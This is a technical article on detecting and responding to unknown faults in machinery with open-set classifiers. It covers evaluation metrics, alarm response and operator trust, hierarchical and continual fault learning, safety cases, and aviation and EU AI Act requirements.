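The results also depend on the size of the fault. When the researchers increased the severity of a change in the lander's motion from 0.1 to 0.8 on their scale, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927, so reporting either number alone would misrepresent the detector. All these figures come from one simulated task and one controller.

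Engineers can only approximate this pairing with real pumps, which cannot be rerun with the same seed. They could record a healthy pump from a cold start through the same sequence of speeds and loads as the faulty one, then compare the two pumps' scores at the same time since start.

### From AUROC to a single threshold

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no plant would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of faulty windows above all normal windows and the other 10% below them. Detector B scores 10% of normal windows above all faulty windows and the other 90% below them. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90.

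| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faulty windows caught at a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 90% | 0% |
| False alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty windows | 100% | 10% |

A plant that needs few false alarms should choose A, because B is useless at that setting. B does better in the last row, so relying on the popular "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" can lead a plant to choose the wrong detector. Engineers also couldn't set the threshold for this metric unless they already had recordings of the unknown fault.

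The lunar lander results also show that a detector can rank faults well but raise too many false alarms in practice. For the stuck engine control, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty time steps also flagged 51% of the fault-free ones. When faults are rare, nearly all alarms at that threshold would be false.

AUROC also does not measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the lander's next state and measures the error. It took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of fault-free data, and many faulty scores were higher than their fault-free counterparts but still below that threshold. For one change in the lander's motion, this detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and a delay of 297 steps. Another detector, which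 summarises recent readings with simple statistics, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 for the same change but raised the alarm after 27 steps.

A short detection delay can also be misleading. On the benchmark's hardest disturbance, a CUSUM detector had the shortest average delay, 146 steps. But its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the onset. The benchmark also records a run with no alarm as a delay of 334 steps, which mixes missed detections with late ones. A clearer report would list the missed runs separately and give the delay for the rest, next to the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

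## Responding to an alarm and making the safety case

An "unknown" alarm is useful only if the response to it is safe. Nobody can look up the repair for an unidentified fault, so the first response must suit many possible causes. Once a mechanic finds the cause, engineers can add the fault to the classifier.

### Continue, slow down, hand over or stop

After an alarm, a machine can continue under closer watch, run at reduced load, wait for a person to decide, or stop. The choice depends mainly on whether the machine has a safe stopped state.

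A cooling-water pump with a standby has a safe stopped state. After an alarm, the control system can start the standby and stop the first pump, and a mechanic can then open it without hurry. If the alarm was false, the plant has lost the cost of an inspection. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state because it has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. If the crew shut down an engine by mistake, they may later need its thrust.

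| Response | Pump with a standby | Aircraft engine in flight | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and watch | Suits a small, steady change | Suits a small change with normal thrust and temperatures | The fault grows faster than expected |
| Reduce load | Lower the speed | Reduce thrust if altitude and speed allow | The symptoms weaken but the fault remains |
| Hand over to a person | A mechanic inspects the pump | The crew checks other instruments and may divert | The person has too little time or information |
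| Stop | Switch to the standby | Shut the engine down only if other evidence points to it | The machine loses a function that it still needs |

In their bearing tests, Song and colleagues found that most errors were known states labelled "unknown", which they consider a cautious way to err. This is true for a pump on the ground, where an extra inspection does no harm, but in flight it is true only if the crew's response to the label is also harmless.

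A wrong response to an alarm can be worse than none. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the crew throttled back the right engine, and the shuddering stopped. This convinced them that the right engine was faulty, so they shut it down. The left engine failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. If the crew had left both engines running, they would have had a healthy one for the landing.

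Symptoms can fade even after the wrong response, as they did at Kegworth. Slowing a pump weakens the vibration from almost any fault, so the unfamiliarity score may drop below its threshold while a crack remains. The alarm should therefore stay on until someone has inspected the pump.

Stopping a pump is not always safe. Engineers normally let a fire pump keep running, even if a fault may destroy it, because losing water during a fire would be worse.

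Handing over to a person works only if they have time to act. If a fault can wreck a machine in ten seconds and an operator needs two minutes to understand the alarm, handing over has the same effect as letting the machine keep running. Designers should set a deadline for the operator's response and decide in advance what the machine does if nobody answers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

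### How operators respond to frequent false alarms

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the share of real alarms in a laboratory task. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to that share. When half the alarms were real, for example, they answered about half of all alarms, and so ignored many real ones.

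If plant operators answer alarms only as often as the alarms are real, a more sensitive detector can make a plant less safe. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unknown faults and 75% of its alarms are real. Operators answer 75% of the alarms, so they act on about 68% of the faults. A lower alarm threshold might catch 99% of the faults, but with only 25% of the alarms real, operators would act on about 25% of the faults.

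*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Of these, 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and did not ignore more of the real ones. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

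The difference may arise because an air traffic controller can see both aircraft on the radar screen and judge an alert independently, while an operator who learns only that a vibration pattern is "unknown" has no such check. The laboratory result is therefore probably the better guide to fault alarms. The display should show which sensors or residuals changed, when the change began, which known state is nearest and whether the operating condition is new. Weak alarms can go to a maintenance list, so that control room operators receive only those that need action now.

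### Naming the group when the exact fault is unknown

"Bearing fault of an unknown kind" is more useful to a mechanic than "unknown". To get such answers from a classifier, engineers arrange the known faults in a tree, with broad groups above the individual faults.

An early use of such a tree in fault diagnosis improved detection without naming the group. Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, worked with 3,732 images of possible defects in hot-rolled steel, sorted into 8 major categories and 13 subcategories. Ordinary training gives the true class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Their method gives related classes a small share:

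l_k = exp(−β·d(k, i)) / Σⱼ exp(−β·d(j, i))

Here i is the true class, and d is the distance in the tree, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. For example, a pump might have two bearing faults, an inner-race pit and an outer-race pit, and two flow faults, a blocked inlet and a leaking seal. With β = 5, the targets for an inner-race pit are 0.913 for itself, 0.075 for the outer-race pit and 0.006 for each flow fault.

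For a new sample, the method takes the targets l_k of the predicted class and compares them with the network's probabilities p_k:

s = −Σ l_k log p_k

If the probabilities match the targets, the score is 0.34. If the 0.075 goes to the blocked inlet instead of the outer-race pit, the score rises to 0.51. The largest probability is 0.913 in both cases, so an ordinary softmax score would not change. The tree therefore helps reveal samples that resemble an odd mixture of faults.

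Sergin and colleagues withheld four defect classes, one at a time. Using the tree raised the median AUROC for all four, with both softmax and ODIN scores. Detection was weakest for a class with only 18 images and no close relatives in the tree; its AUROC was about 0.7 with ordinary softmax.

Other researchers have used trees to give partial answers. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) multiplies the probabilities along each path through the tree and stops at a broad group when the evidence for a single class is weak. For example, if a pump has a 95% probability of having a bearing fault, and such a fault has a 55% probability of being an inner-race pit, the pit's overall probability is only 52%. A system that requires 90% would stop at "bearing fault".

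These probabilities have the same weakness as any softmax output. Given an electrical fault outside the tree, the classifier must still divide its probability between "bearing" and "flow", and could assign 95% to "bearing". The system therefore needs to check at each level whether the sample belongs there. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) trains separate networks at several depths of the tree and combines them in one probabilistic model, which assigns an unfamiliar image to its broad group. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) addresses the same problem when only some of the training data have labels.

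The class trees in this research often come from biology or product catalogues. Engineers should group machine faults by the response they require, so inner-race and outer-race pits belong together. A sensor fault needs its own branch even if it resembles a flow fault in the data, since stopping the pump will not repair the sensor. Reporting the wrong group can do more harm than reporting "unknown" if it sends the crew to the wrong part of the plant.

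### From an alarm to a new class

When an alarm occurs, the system should save the raw signal from before and after it, because the network's features may lack the information that identifies the fault. At 12,000 two-byte readings a second, an hour of one vibration signal takes about 86 megabytes. The system should also record the operating settings, the score, the software version and what the operator did.

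Only an inspection can supply a reliable label. If the mechanic finds nothing, the alarm may have been false, or a new operating condition or an intermittent fault may have triggered it. Engineers should mark recordings from such cases as unresolved and keep them separate, because adding them to the normal data could teach the system to ignore a real fault.

In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues (2026) follow the process from alarm to new class for ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by rapid vibration. Their 270 samples combine three tool conditions (new, worn and damaged) with three surface conditions (clean, contaminated and polished). They trained a network on the six combinations with a new or worn tool and held out the three with a damaged tool as unknowns.

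The detector applies PCA to the features of each known class. A sample fits a class if each retained component is within three standard deviations of the class average, and the detector labels a sample unknown if it fits no class. It flagged every sample from a damaged tool as unknown, and the system correctly classified 94% of the known samples.

The method then groups the unknown samples to reduce the work of labelling. It computes each sample's average similarity to each of the six known classes and clusters the samples by these six numbers. Two different faults can get the same six numbers if each known class resembles both faults equally. The clusters had a purity of 72%, meaning 72% of samples matched the most common condition in their cluster.

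Eslaminia and colleagues consider this good enough to start an update, because it needs only a few correct labels. But someone still has to check each sample used in the update. If a mechanic inspects one weld and gives its whole cluster the same label, more than a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Even when the label matches the cluster's most common condition, five randomly chosen samples have only about a 19% chance of all being labelled correctly.

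To update the classifier, the researchers froze the network's first two layers and retrained the rest with five labelled samples of one new class and about 25 of each old one. The updated classifier was 98% accurate on samples it had not seen, and its only errors were mistaking one old class for another. When the researchers added three classes at once with very few labelled samples, accuracy fell and varied more between repeats, mainly because the network confused the new classes with each other.

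The study does not report whether the updated system still detects other unknown faults. The new class needs its own acceptance region, and five samples can define at most four PCA directions. If that region is too wide, the system may classify the next unknown fault as the new class.

### Forgetting the old faults

A network trained only on a new fault can lose its ability to recognise the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured this on the Tennessee Eastman process in *Few-shot Class-incremental Fault Diagnosis by Preserving Class-Agnostic Knowledge with Dual-Granularity Representations* (2025). They started with two classes and added two more in each of four further sessions, with 48 training samples per fault. After each session, they tested the network on every class introduced so far.

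The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first row gives the calculated accuracy of a network that recognises the two newest classes perfectly and no others.

| Method | 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two newest classes | 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning on new classes | 99.4 | 47.0 | 32.0 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| iCaRL | 98.7 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
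| SCLIFD | 99.4 | 76.3 | 92.6 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| Proposed method | 99.2 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 84.5 | 73.0 |

Fine-tuning stays close to the first row or below it, so the network has probably forgotten almost everything except the latest faults. The other three methods retrain on some stored old samples and also train the new network to imitate the previous one. The proposed method adds a second network that learns general features without fault labels. This method may store 100 samples in all, or ten per class by the end.

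A plant uses the latest version of its classifier, so the result after the last session matters more to it than the average over the five sessions, which Yang, Wang and colleagues emphasise. Their method had the higher average, 90.4% against 86.5% for SCLIFD, but SCLIFD was ahead by more than 8 percentage points after the last session. SCLIFD also led at that stage when each fault had only 20 training samples.

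Most plants can avoid much of this problem by keeping their old recordings and retraining on everything. *ProDER*, a 2025 study of fault prediction in electricity grids, tested nine successive updates and reports an accuracy of 0.628 for cumulative learning, which retains earlier data, and 0.083 for fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier faults, also scored 0.083. Special methods are more useful where memory is scarce or an owner will not share old data.

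After every update, engineers should retest each old state separately, because a classifier with ten equally common classes can misclassify every example of one and still be 90% accurate. They should also set the threshold again with fresh recordings and repeat the held-out tests. The newly added fault can no longer serve as an unknown in those tests.

### What an assessor needs

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For an open-set classifier, it should start with the operating limits, which are the machine models, loads, speeds, temperatures and sensors that the evidence covers. It should also state what happens outside those limits, because tests at loads up to 3 horsepower don't show how well the classifier works at 4 horsepower.

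The assessor then needs separate evidence for each of the six kinds of unknown.

| Kind of unknown | Test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| New fault mode | Hold out whole fault modes | False acceptance rate and delay for each mode |
| Two known faults together | Record or simulate pairs | Share answered with both names or "unknown" |
| Known fault at an unseen severity | Leave out some sizes | Share given the right name |
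| Sensor fault | Add offsets, frozen values and lost signals | Share that leads to a sensor check |
| New unit of the same machine | Test on units absent from training | False alarm rate and accuracy on known faults |
| New operating mode | Leave out some loads and speeds | False alarm rate and share reported as a new condition |

A detector that catches every one of a few held-out fault modes could still miss a large share of other unknown fault modes, so the safety case also needs a fallback that does not depend on the classifier. A pressure relief valve opens regardless of what caused the pressure to rise, much as the Cruise taxi's wheel-speed check stopped the car without identifying the collision. After the 787 battery failures, Boeing enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft and contains a fire regardless of why the cells overheated.

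Independence has to extend to the sensors, power supply and software. Suppose the classifier and a separate pressure trip each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 1% of cases. But if 4% of faults disable a sensor that both use, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, the combined miss rate is about 5%.

Monitoring in service has to cover faults that the system accepted as normal. The alarm record shows how many "unknown" answers were false, but it doesn't include these missed faults, so engineers should compare findings from routine inspections and repairs with the classifier's earlier answers. They should also track the share of "unknown" answers on each machine, because a gradual rise may indicate sensor drift or a changed process. The safety case should specify in advance how large a rise will trigger a review or the classifier's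 removal from service.

### What current standards and law require

The main texts require developers to look for unforeseen hazards, justify the remaining risk and plan for failures, but they set no minimum detection rate for unknown faults.

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when software misreads a scene. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Manufacturers must show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They must also search for unknown ones and argue that the risk from any they have not found is acceptably low. Testing alone rarely proves this, because showing with 95% confidence that an unknown hazard occurs less than once in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of representative driving in which none occurs.

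ISO 26262 covers a broken part. But if a classifier mislabels it because its training data lacked that fault, the mistake reflects the kind of limitation ISO 21448 addresses.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI more directly. It includes the risk from "output insufficiencies", which would cover a confident wrong answer to an unfamiliar input. It also describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's 2024 draft has sections on threshold design and on architectural measures, where a detector and an independent fallback would belong. The document does not detail particular AI methods, so manufacturers have to choose and justify their own detector.

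The EU AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. An unlisted fault can therefore matter under Article 15 even if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including, where appropriate, a way to stop the system in a safe state.

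These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in water and electricity supply. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they apply from 2 August 2028.

In aviation, the Act takes effect through the sector's own rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. In Issue 02 of its more technical Concept Paper, from March 2024, EASA asks applicants to check that their data cover the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. One suggested method is to divide the range of each operating parameter into steps and count the data points in each resulting box.

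Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, read the guidance as requiring proof of complete coverage. This standard is demanding because dividing each of six parameters into ten steps gives a million combinations to cover. The Concept Paper says that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. Even full coverage of altitudes, speeds and temperatures would provide no evidence about an unrecorded fault, since healthy flights alone could cover every combination. Applicants therefore need separate evidence on faults.

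*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) concludes that the guidance requires supervision of the operating conditions in flight and a check that they match the training data. Issue 02 does not accept systems that keep learning in service, so engineers who want to add a newly found fault must train and verify a new version on the ground.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. If an unknown fault occurs on an aircraft with no one on board, control can be handed over only to someone on the ground. If the radio link also fails, the aircraft must select a safe response automatically.
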